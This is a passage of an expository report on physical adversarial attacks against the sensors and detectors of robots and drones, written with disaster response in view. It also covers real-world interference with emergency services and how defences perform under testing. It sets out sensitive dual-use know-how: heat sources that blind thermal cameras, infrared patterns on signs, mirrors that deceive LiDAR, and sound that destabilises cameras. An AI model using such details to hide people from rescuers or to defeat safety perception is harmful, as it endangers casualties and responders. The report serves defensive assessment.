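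The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) repeats the 50% and 45% figures and warns about systems that rely on the thermal image when the visible one is dark. A false heat image can then determine the combined result. A team searching at night faces the same risk, whether software or a person combines the images.

Outdoors, the researchers mounted the cameras on a wheeled robot and then on a car. The detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without a heat source, but with one they missed the pedestrian in every picture from the Boson and the T2S, by day and by night. The table gives the results at 40 km/h as ranges across the three detectors.

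| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Boson | 100% | at least 55% |
| T2S | 93–100% | at least 92% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 84% |

The abstract's 91% success rate for false obstacles is therefore the figure for the most vulnerable camera. The 100% for the Boson also needs a caveat, because in the first outdoor test, and presumably in the later ones, the researchers set its equalisation limit high enough to force an even stretch, to imitate a scene with very varied temperatures. The result applies to the camera in that state, and the public collections suggest that many cameras are in it only some of the time.

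The attacks also differ greatly in range. The car began its approach to the hidden pedestrian from 50 metres. Calibration ghosts appeared only if the source was within about 3 metres of the camera and stayed in view for several seconds or longer. Lens ghosts, which the researchers tested only on the Boson, needed a source 1 to 2 metres away. When the robot drove towards the source at 2.5 km/h, lens ghosts fooled Faster R-CNN in 76% of images but the two YOLO models in only 28% and 24%.

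None of the trials used a flying drone, although the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* presents the findings as relevant to aerial drones. The attack on equalisation seems the most likely to work against a drone in flight. With the thermal camera from the previous section, a hand-sized source 100 metres below would fill about one pixel. In the formula, one very hot pixel is enough to raise hₘₐₓ, but a real lens spreads the source's heat over several pixels and lowers the peak. A calibration ghost requires the source to stay in the same part of the picture, so a drone waiting on the ground is probably more exposed than one flying a search pattern.

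### Fires, hot debris and the proposed fixes

A burning house raises hₘₐₓ just as a planted heat source does, and it is hot over a much larger area. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name sunlight and vehicle exhausts as natural causes of the same errors. Disaster sites add flames, embers, generators and sun-heated sheet metal. A casualty near a fire could therefore fade from the thermal image without any tampering, and this is likely to happen far more often than an attack.

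An accident and an attack darken the finished picture in the same way, so the team can't tell from it which one happened. The original heat readings are more useful, if the camera saves them, because they show where the hot spot was and how hot it was. The team can then check for something burning there. An unexplained hot spot is still weak evidence of an attack, since debris can smoulder under rubble without visible flame. A calibration ghost is even harder to explain, because the object that caused it may have left the camera's view minutes earlier.

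The team doesn't have to decide during the search, because turning the camera until the hot object is out of view restores the contrast in both cases, unless the object has already left a calibration ghost. An operator is also more likely to notice this failure than the silent misses in *AegisBench*, since the picture turns dark around one bright spot. Software that reports only the people it detects doesn't show the operator this change.

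Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a fix for each weakness. Their fix for equalisation is to ignore narrow spikes of very hot pixels when the camera stretches the readings. In the example above, leaving out the reading of 16,500 would restore the full contrast between person and ground. With this change, Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian beside the heat source in 96.3% of frames at 20 metres and in all frames at 10 metres or less.

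The calibration fix stops updating a pixel's error estimate once the estimate has risen for too many frames in a row. It removed the ghost in the researchers' test. To check that the fix doesn't affect real people in the image, they had someone stand in view for five minutes. Updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, because small body movements kept interrupting the rise, and Faster R-CNN still detected the person with 92% confidence. The fix for lens ghosts finds very hot regions and dims the point opposite each one. It removed every ghost in the test.

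Most of these tests used the same kind of compact source as the attacks. The researchers also checked the equalisation fix on 565 driving pictures with natural heat such as sunlight, and it changed them little. That is reassuring for ordinary roads but is weak evidence about wildfires, which cover many pixels at many temperatures and may not form a narrow spike. Dimming the point opposite a fire could also darken a casualty lying there.

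A rescue team can't make these changes to a closed camera, because they belong in the manufacturer's software. According to the University of Florida, the researchers report their findings to manufacturers, but Sara Rampazzi, who leads the group, doesn't expect to hear back. A team can at least test its own camera by putting a safe, known heat source in view and checking whether a volunteer disappears.

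### Infrared light on a visible-light camera

An ordinary camera's sensor responds to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Many cameras block this light with a filter, but some carmakers leave the filter out so their cameras work better in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used such cameras to test infrared patterns projected onto traffic signs. A driver sees a normal sign, but the camera also records the pattern, which makes the software classify the sign as a different one.

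The researchers could choose which wrong answer the system gave, for example a 30 km/h limit in place of 100. With the camera 4 metres from the sign, the attacks succeeded every time indoors and in 80% to 100% of cases in a car park, depending on the scenario, though the rate was 70% for one further pair of signs. They then drove towards the signs from 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 km/h, and the attacks succeeded in about 80% to 99% of frames.

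In one of these videos, the software gave the intended wrong answer in 162 of 163 frames. This supports the earlier argument that more frames of the same approach may not help.

Bright light is the attack's main constraint. In simulation, the share of speed limits that the attack could change to another chosen limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 and 5% at 5,000. Open daylight commonly exceeds 10,000 lux, so the attack mainly threatens cameras in shade, indoors or after dark. The projector also stood 2 metres from the sign with a clear line of sight, and the researchers aligned the pattern by hand while watching the camera's image.

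The experiments did not include a drone. A hillside is much larger and rougher than a sign, and an attacker would have to light enough of it for a camera 50 metres overhead to record the pattern. The finding matters more for ground robots that read signs and labels, if their cameras lack the filter. A team can ask the supplier whether a camera has the filter before buying it.

Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for the attack. It divides the picture into separate shapes and raises an alarm if there are too many, because a traffic sign has few distinct shapes and the infrared pattern adds many more. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

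| Pictures | F1 score | Attacked signs missed | False alarms on normal signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera standing still | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Camera in a moving car | 85% | 25% | 3% |

These figures are probably a little optimistic. The researchers chose the alarm threshold using the same pictures they tested it on, and the best threshold was 22 shapes for the still camera but 9 for the moving one, a drop they attribute mainly to small, distant signs. The method also depends on the target being simple. Rubble, forest and flooded streets are full of separate shapes, so a high count there would not be informative.

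### Mirrors and laser ranging

LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. If a pulse comes back after a time Δt and c is the speed of light, the distance is

d = c × Δt ÷ 2.

Lidar distance calculations assume that the pulse travelled in a straight line both ways, but a mirror can redirect it. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used flat mirrors to hide a real object and to create a false one. A bystander could see the mirrors but might take them for part of a sign or a shop front.

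They hid a traffic cone from a stationary car 4 metres away by putting a mirror between them. The mirror reflected the LiDAR pulses towards other surfaces, and the cone disappeared from the data at every mirror angle they tried. The car's mapping software then marked the spot as free space, which is a worse error than a gap in the data because a gap might prompt the car to slow down.

A false object appears when pulses bounce off the mirror, hit something else and return by the same route. The LiDAR measures the combined distance to the mirror and from there to the object, and places the object straight ahead, behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres away and reflects a wall 7 metres from it, the wall appears to be 12 metres away, in empty space.

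With a medium-sized mirror, the detector labelled the false object a car with 65% confidence, and a larger mirror raised that to 74%. Yahia and colleagues then let the complete driving software control a real car at 8 km/h. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the false object. The mirror's angle determined whether the car stopped well before the turn or braked abruptly midway through it.

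The mirror needs a clear line of sight to the LiDAR and an angle that suits the vehicle's route, and the false object appears only within a certain range of distances. The team tested one family of LiDAR at short range in clear, dry weather, and did not test a drone. A drone on a planned route could pass through a position near a building where the attack works, but probably only briefly.

Mirror-like surfaces are common after a disaster. Yahia and colleagues list wet roads, windows and glossy car bodies among surfaces that reflect this way. By the same geometry, still floodwater could make a wall appear upside down below the surface, and a ground robot might register the reflection as a deep hole.

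The researchers also tried a thermal camera as a check. The mirror in front of the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on a warmer road, and the false car had no heat of its own. The check is weaker when the mirror and the road are at similar temperatures. A nearby fire could weaken it further by darkening the thermal image, and an attacker could do the same by bringing a heat source along with the mirror.

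### Sound that shakes the picture

Many cameras contain a motion sensor that measures shaking so the camera can move its lens to cancel the blur. Sound at the right pitch makes the sensor register movement that isn't happening. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that the camera then corrects for this false movement and blurs the picture, even though the camera is still.

The blur has an unusual form. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which simulates the attack on software that tracks objects through video, describes the displacement as a sine wave,

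d(t) = A × sin(ωt),

where A is the largest displacement and ω sets the speed of the vibration. The movement slows down before each turn, so the lens spends a third of its time in the outermost 13% of its travel on either side. An object therefore shows a double edge, which a detector trained on ordinary blur may never have met.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* puts the limit of the lens's movement at about 1% to 3% of the picture's width, or 40 to 120 pixels in a picture 4,000 pixels wide. Movement this small would barely affect a nearby car that fills the frame, but a person in a drone photograph is so small that they could blur into the ground.

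Sound can also shake the camera directly. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that low-pitched sound in two narrow bands lowered a detector's success rate by nearly 10% compared with silence, probably because the camera housing resonated. A loss of that size matters in a rescue, but darkness and dust reduced performance far more in *AegisBench*.

*Banshee* (2026) is the experiment closest to an attack on a search drone. It aims sound at gimbals, the motorised mounts that keep a drone's camera steady. The sound creates false motion readings that swing the whole camera, and tracking software may switch to a different target. Software that removes blur helps little because the movement is too large. Foam or other insulation can weaken the sound but adds weight, and a loud enough source may still get through.

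*Banshee* also describes a way to detect the attack. Software can estimate the camera's motion from the images alone and compare it with the motion sensor's readings. A mismatch suggests that something is disturbing the sensor. The check needs only the existing camera, so a manufacturer could add it in an update.

Sound needs less precise aiming than a projected pattern and works in the dark, but it has to match the resonance of the particular device. In open air, its level also drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 34 decibels lower at 50 metres than at 1 metre. Somebody on the ground would need a very loud source to affect a drone at search height. The pitch that disturbs a sensor may be too high for people to hear, but the low notes that shook the camera housing were audible. Rotor noise and vibration could either mask the effect or add to it, so results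 from a camera on a bench would not apply directly to a drone in flight.

### Flashing emergency lights

The emergency lights on responders' own vehicles can interfere with detection. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) found that these lights make a detector's confidence in the vehicle rise and fall, sometimes below the level at which the software would report it. Flare from the lights changes the vehicle's colours in the image. The size of the swings differed between detectors, but the effect appeared in every detector tested and in footage from seven driver-assistance systems.

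Feldman and colleagues began the work after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The experiments don't show that the lights caused those crashes. GovTech's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems?* reports that the team tested systems built into dash cams bought online, and that the effect was strongest in the dark. The camera has to face the lights, but nobody has to aim them at it. These road tests measured vehicle detection, so they don't show whether a drone above a lit incident scene would miss a person on the ground.

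The disturbance comes and goes several times a second, unlike a printed pattern or a steady infrared projection. Video at 25 frames a second will usually include good frames between the flashes, so software that keeps a detection for about a second should work much better than software that processes each frame separately.

The researchers also built a correction, Caracetamol, which they tested with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. On a scale of 0 to 1, it raised the average confidence in the car by 0.20 and the lower end of the range by 0.33. The second increase matters more because the software fails to detect the car when confidence is low. Caracetamol processes 30 to 50 frames a second, which is fast enough for live video.

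## What has happened in real emergencies

In much of the interference that officials have documented in real emergencies, people disrupted a response while pursuing some other aim, with ordinary equipment and no knowledge of any model. The flashing lights of a parked fire engine can likewise confuse a detector without anyone intending it.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed use of an optimised adversarial input against a disaster-response system. A search in October 2026 found no such case, and none in which an intruder on a rescue service's network altered the service's images. The search covered news reports, statements by fire, aviation and rail authorities, and some entries in public collections of AI incidents.

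### The nearest recorded attacks

The closest cases involve face recognition. A fact sheet from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites losses of over $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the same case under "Adversarial Example" but describes it as a camera hijack. Two people in China used the hijack to get into a local government's tax system and, from 2018, sent false invoices through a shell company. Someone who controls the camera feed can replace the whole picture, so the "adversarial" label is not evidence that anyone calculated a small perturbation.

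According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, another ATLAS case was an exercise in which MITRE's own team used physical means to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another.

ATLAS now grades each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, the PGD attack on aerial disaster pictures is feasible, and FlyTrap's umbrella, which worked on commercial drones, is arguably demonstrated. Because the grade applies to the technique regardless of its target, a method that criminals have used on a tax office could rank as realized even if nobody has tried it on a search drone.

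### What an empty record can show

How much the lack of cases means depends on how likely anyone is to recognise an attack and report it publicly. Call that chance q. If it is the same for every attack and the attacks are independent, the probability that N attacks leave no public record at all is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If people recognise and report half of all attacks, the chance that five attacks would all go unrecorded is about 3%, so an empty record would be good evidence that there have been fewer than five. If they recognise and report one in a hundred, the chance that fifty attacks would all go unrecorded is about 60%, and it would fall below 5% only with about 300 attacks.

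For attacks that hide people from a detector, q is probably much nearer to the second figure, because a missed person triggers no alarm and detectors miss people in darkness and smoke even without an attacker. To tell an attack from an ordinary miss, an investigator would need the original picture, the picture as the model received it, the model's version and the score it gave. An early version of the ATLAS catalogue, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, warned that AI systems in everyday use have "little to no logging and alerting". That description is several years old and covers AI systems generally, but a volunteer rescue team is unlikely to have better logging or alerting than a large company.

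Some cases may also be in records the public can't see. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Anonymity makes organisations more willing to admit to an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the cases.

The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. A better reason to think so is that few emergency decisions have depended on detection software for long, and an attacker would have had little to gain from misleading it.

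### Drones over wildfires

Simpler kinds of interference are much better documented. On 9 January 2025, during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, a consumer drone hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that drops water on fires, with two crew on board. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the operator had launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it.

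The collision made a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the left wing, which mechanics found after the plane landed. Repairs cost at least $65,169. The plane was out of action for five days, according to Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025). A judge sentenced the operator to 14 days in prison. KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports that authorities saw no indication that he meant to hit the aircraft.

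Firefighting aircraft have to leave when somebody reports a drone nearby, so a drone can stop air operations without hitting anything. In June 2026, aircraft left a fire close to homes in San Diego for about half an hour for this reason, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Drone interference during wildfires could end in a ‘catastrophic result’*. A month later, a drone struck a police helicopter at a brush fire in Los Angeles and temporarily grounded it, as FireRescue1's *Drone strikes LAPD helicopter during Calif. brush fire* (2026) reports. The rule covers all air operations that support the firefighting, so it presumably also grounds the fire service's own camera drones. An intruder could then deprive the service of its aerial pictures without touching its software.

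Official counts of drone incidents at wildfires disagree. In *Busy airspace* (2026), an article distributed by the military news service DVIDS, the US Forest Service gives 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, including 184 at the Palisades Fire and the nearby Eaton Fire. The Interior Department counted 53 incursions that year, and AVweb's *Drones Ground Arkansas Firefighting Aircraft* (2026) reports that 44 of them interfered with firefighting flights or threatened to. Excluding the two Los Angeles fires lowers the Forest Service's total to 34, which still doesn't match the Interior Department's count. The two agencies may define an incident differently.

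The number of reported drone incursions also depends on detection equipment. In Los Angeles, a task force with equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone switches it on made 49 detections and intercepts in one day. San Diego has no such equipment, and a police sergeant there told The Spokesman-Review that drones probably fly over every fire without anyone noticing. In August 2026, officials at the fires around Spokane, Washington, detected more than 21 incursions in one day, according to UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example* (2026). The national count for the year had been 19 as of 20 July. If agencies miss this many drones that the right equipment could detect, they would probably miss far more perturbations, because they have no equipment to detect them.

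### Jammed and falsified satellite signals

Jamming drowns out navigation satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing imitates them so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Both use radio signals that people cannot perceive. Imperceptible interference of this kind has already affected rescue flights, though it acted on navigation receivers rather than cameras.

In Norway in 2019, two truck drivers tried to jam their own receivers to deceive the equipment that records driving and rest times. They were caught because they also disrupted an air ambulance approaching a hospital near Oslo, according to *Jamming*, an article by the Norwegian defence research institute (FFI). In Finnmark, in the far north, the jamming comes from Russia. The Gaze's *Russia’s Arctic GPS Jamming Disrupts Norwegian Air Ambulance Flights*, citing The Telegraph, says that Norway accuses Russia of systematically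 disrupting its air ambulance helicopters. The director of the region's rescue coordination centre told The Barents Observer that he feared delayed rescues and a greater risk to life, but he did not report a death.

Finnmark also shows that reports of jamming can fall even as jamming becomes more common. People there reported signal disturbances on 294 days in 2023. Jamming then became so common that the communications authority asked them to stop reporting it, according to High North News' *Stops Registering GPS Disruptions in Finnmark, Northern Norway*. The authority still monitors the area for changes.

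After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, India sent six military aircraft with relief supplies and rescue teams. Unnamed sources quoted in Deccan Herald's *Crew is capable of handing degraded GPS availability* said that most of the six experienced GPS spoofing of unknown origin. According to Telangana Today, the first crew noticed the interference, so the later ones flew in expecting it. The Indian Air Force replied that its crews could handle such situations and had completed every mission as planned, according to Rediff's *Crew well capable* (2025). Nothing published shows that anyone aimed the signals at the relief flights, and Myanmar was in a civil war at the time.

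The most serious case involved no attacker. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance on its way to collect a patient crashed into a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) shows that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and had notified pilots in advance. Shortly after midnight, the crew reported losing GPS to air traffic control, and controllers asked the military to stop. The crew then reported that they could see the town of Ruidoso and would land by sight. At about 00:10, a supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming, and the plane crashed about five minutes later.

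Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the accident. In Newsday (2026), a retired airline pilot argues that losing GPS should not bring down an aeroplane, since crews can use ground-based navigation or fly by sight, and that other factors must have been involved. The timing alone is not enough to show how much the jamming contributed.

Investigators could reconstruct the interference almost minute by minute from the aircraft's position reports. These normally arrived every two or three seconds. They slowed to about one a minute during the jamming, recovered when the jamming stopped, and slowed again when it resumed. Three other crews also reported losing GPS. An attack on a person detector would leave no comparable record unless the team had saved the model's scores.

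Jamming can affect disaster imagery too. The Interior Department's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin for wildfire aviation, warns that drones may lose obstacle avoidance, automatic return and photogrammetry (combining overlapping photographs into maps). If spoofing shifted a search drone's recorded position by 300 metres, the software could correctly detect a missing hiker and still send the ground team into the wrong valley. The bulletin describes malicious jamming and spoofing as rare in the continental United States, so a team there is more likely to encounter interference from a military test or faulty equipment.

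### The Lancaster bridge photograph

On 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. Social media users then shared a picture that appeared to show part of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster in ruins, although the bridge was undamaged. According to LBC, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at about 00:30, stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it, and fully reopened the line at around 02:00.

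The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) quotes Network Rail's complaint that such images cost taxpayers money and add to front-line staff's work. The rail minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. In such cases, it slows or stops trains and sends someone to look, while other staff check cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure.

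The picture misled people rather than a model, and nobody had to optimise it. A damage-mapping model would probably have graded the bridge as damaged too, because a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge contains the features such a model should detect. A defence against small perturbations would not help, since the model would have classified the picture correctly. Someone would have to establish whether the picture was genuine.

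The hoax also worked because Network Rail was rightly cautious. Even a doubtful report of a collapsed bridge justifies an inspection, so the picture only had to be believable until someone reached the bridge. To keep trains running over a bridge that really had collapsed, a hoaxer would also have had to overcome the drivers' reports, the cameras and the sensors.

Incident databases classify such cases inconsistently. In the OECD monitor that carries *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), one assessment treats the fake picture as harm caused by an AI system. Another treats the story as background information, on the grounds that the hoax caused the delay and AI only helped to expose it. Incident counts from such a database therefore depend partly on which news articles it assesses.

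### Who might interfere, and why

The largest group of people in these records did not intend to interfere. The Forest Service describes drone operators over fires as criminal, careless or clueless, and the man whose drone hit the Super Scooper wanted to see the damage. A safety assessment that considers only deliberate attackers would leave out the group that has grounded the most aircraft.

Armed forces use jamming to protect themselves from satellite-guided bombs and drones, according to FFI's article, which suggests that Russia may also be training its troops or showing what it can do. None of these aims requires hostility to rescuers. An army might also want to hide damage or casualties from relief organisations that map them by satellite, but any use of adversarial perturbations for this is conjecture.

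People have also interfered to avoid discovery, as the truck drivers did. Someone hiding from a police search might similarly wear clothing that a detector misses, or simply stay under trees. Using such clothing is plausible because the person controls what the camera sees and has a strong reason to try, but there is no confirmed case of it.

The use of perturbations in fraudulent damage claims is conjecture. The Chinese tax case is evidence that criminals will work to defeat a recognition system when a lot of money is at stake. A homeowner who wanted a sound roof to look damaged from the air would probably find it easier to lay a tarpaulin than to apply a calculated pattern, and a tarpaulin would look normal after a storm. If the agency accepts photographs from the public, the homeowner could submit a fabricated one.

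The Lancaster picture is one clear case of a hoax, but calling it a hoax doesn't establish why someone made it. The person may have wanted attention, or may not have expected anyone to stop a train.

### Whether attackers will always choose cruder means

These cases support a common objection to research on adversarial perturbations, which is that an attacker who can ground firefighting aircraft with a consumer drone or stop trains with a fake photograph has no reason to study a detector's gradients. Crude methods also give immediate feedback, because anyone watching the fire can see the aircraft leave, whereas someone who tries to hide a person from a search tool may never learn whether it worked.

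However, we can't conclude from the record that attackers always choose crude means, because it consists mostly of interference that somebody noticed. If subtle attacks had also happened, the list of known cases might look much the same. The comparison below therefore combines documented events with estimates for the two kinds of attack that have no recorded use in an emergency.

| Interference | Cost to the person responsible | How easily responders notice | Duration of the effect |
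|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a fire | A consumer drone and the risk of prosecution | At once if someone sees it, but many go unseen | 15 to 30 minutes per sighting; five days for the damaged plane |
| Jamming or spoofing | A transmitter, illegal for civilians in Norway | Usually within minutes, when positions fail or jump | As long as the transmission lasts |
| Fabricated photograph | An image generator and a social media account | As soon as someone inspects the place | About 90 minutes in Lancaster |
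| Small perturbation in a file (estimate) | Access to the file and a similar model to work on | Possibly never | Until someone checks the picture or the place again |
| Patterned clothing (estimate) | A printed or thermal pattern, and trials to make it work | Easily by an operator who looks at the picture | As long as the pattern works and the person wears it |

The objection holds for an attacker who wants disruption, because a small perturbation would take more effort and disrupt less than a drone or a hoax. Drones and hoaxes have brief effects, but half an hour without aircraft can be enough for a fire to reach houses, and the attacker can repeat the disruption.

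The claim that attackers always prefer the noisiest or simplest tool is weaker when an attacker needs the responders to carry on as normal. Jamming warns the crew that something is wrong, and the drivers in Norway gave themselves away by jamming an ambulance. The tax fraud contradicts the claim, because the criminals chose deception over disruption. They could continue only while the system kept accepting false faces as real, so shutting it down would have been useless to them.

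Deception doesn't require a mathematically small perturbation. The criminals hijacked a camera. A small perturbation is worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker controls only part of the data, as with the weather satellite.

Either kind of deception could become more common if agencies let software make decisions that people now check. A relief fund that paid claims automatically based on a damage map would give fraudsters the same opportunity the tax office did, because they would profit from every false result and nobody would look at the images.

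## How defences perform when tested

An agency that lets software make decisions without a person looking at the pictures has to rely more on technical defences. Researchers have tested many of these, but a defence's score depends heavily on whether the tester tried to get around it.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Suppose a team protects its detector by rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A very small change to a value of 100 has no effect, because the program still rounds it to 96. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A tester who ran only PGD would conclude that the defence works. But if an attacker raises the value to 105, the program rounds it to 112, so a change of 5 in the image becomes a change of 16 in the model's input.

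An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a rounding defence, the attacker would calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result with the rounding in place. If a defence alters pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, much as expectation over transformation averages over views.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how defences that only hide the gradient leave the model's weakness in place. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting aerial car detectors, reports that later attacks overcame two older defences, JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean ones. US defence budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) also describe existing defences as brittle, and attribute this to weak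 testing and a focus on individual attacks.

Building an adaptive attack takes skill, which may have protected some weak defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models such as GPT-4o could write one when given the paper and code for each published defence. In one set of tests, the models broke two defences when they could run and correct their code. They usually failed because an attack requires several difficult steps in a row. Much better coding models have since replaced them, so a defence should not depend on attackers lacking skill.

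### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training uses altered pictures to train the model. Yan and Yin give its aim as finding the model weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that causes the largest error L on picture x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average (E) of that worst error over the training pictures. In practice, PGD approximates the inner search. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training, but the finished model runs no slower.

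A model trained on one kind of attack may resist only that kind. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore scores models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks (*Does simple trump complex?*, 2025). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from this leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives averages for the three groups in which the change to each pixel is capped.

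| Pictures and budget | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. An attack designed for a particular model could lower its score further. The entries run to 2024, so newer models may do better.

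Bunzel emphasises larger losses, averaging 12 to 29 points for these three groups, which come from comparing each model with the best ordinary model on record. This comparison overstates the loss caused by adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have larger or better designs. The last column instead compares models of the same design, or of a similar one where no exact match existed. Adversarial training does not always cause a loss, as one ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

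Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If p is the chance that somebody has altered the picture that matters, and an ordinary model always fails on altered pictures, then by the ImageNet averages adversarial training gives more correct answers only when

46.7 × p > 8.5 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 15%. With the loss of about two points that Kose and Zhou reported on aerial disaster pictures, the figure would be about 4%. Few mountain rescue teams have reason to think that an attack is that likely. A relief fund that pays claims from uploaded photographs might.

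### Filtering pictures and masking patches

Other defences leave the model unchanged and clean the image first, for example by compressing it as a JPEG to remove fine detail. Wang and colleagues tested a JPEG-based defence on aerial images of cars with patches on their roofs. It worked well against patches of random pixels but gave little protection against optimised patches, because attackers make those smooth enough to print.

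Masking defences try to find and cover the patch before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences using 94 kinds of patch that hide people. The researchers built the patches with 13 attack methods and full knowledge of 11 detectors, but did not adapt them to the defences. The scores below are average precision for people, out of 100. "Lowest" is the worst result for any detector and attack.

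| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean score | Lowest score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | A model trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| PAD | Unusual image statistics, then a large segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 | About 30 s |
| NutNet | A generative model that learns what clean pictures look like | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |

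The best three defences have nearly equal means, but their times differ by a factor of several hundred. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, while NutNet best preserved the detection of people, so a supplier's "patches detected" figure is a poor guide to how many people the system will find.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera, scoring 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. PAD fell behind several others because it tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. That error could be common in mountain rescue; for example, a defence that masks out-of-place areas might have covered the red helmet on Monviso.

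The researchers then attacked the defences with knowledge of how they work. SAC failed easily, and a smoother patch defeated LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels. PAD withstood the attacks, as did DIFFender, which uses an image generator with a random element. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to complexity and randomness, which make useful gradients hard to obtain. The same difficulty misled testers before 2018, so a better attack may still succeed. The case for Zmask and Jedi is stronger because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But their mean scores were only 56.7 and 58.9 before the attacks were adapted to them.

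Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to mask. NutNet improved the score by only 7 and 10 points against the two kinds tested, compared with 31 to 38 points against three more artificial-looking kinds. However, the natural-looking patches also did much less damage, so an attacker who wants an inconspicuous pattern gives up much of its effect. Without any defence, the detectors scored 71 to 73 against the natural-looking patches and 34 to 44 against the others.

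Patch detectors depend heavily on their training examples. Retraining SAC on a larger collection of examples raised its score against one unfamiliar patch from 4 to 71. The score of another defence, Adyolo, rose only from 18 to 22 against the same patch.

### Random patches in the training data

Rescue teams rarely have tens of thousands of labelled pictures for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 from each of two places, a side street filmed from above and a car park filmed by a drone. Their roof patches were like those in the trial by Du and colleagues. With so little data, adversarial training was unstable and gave poor results.

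Their alternative, ARMOR, pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars in the training pictures and blacks out everything except the cars. This teaches the detector to rely on the car rather than the road around it. Blacking out the background also made the detector report cars where there were none, so the final phase of training mixes ordinary pictures back in.

| Average confidence in cars, side street | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
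|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch built on the original model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch built against the trained model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch built on the original model | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The strongest variant of the attack that the researchers tried lowered ARMOR's score to 0.48, just under the usual reporting threshold of 0.5. Other defences scored 0.14 to 0.30 against a patch built for the model they all shared. A patch built for each defence might have lowered those scores further, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate ARMOR's advantage.

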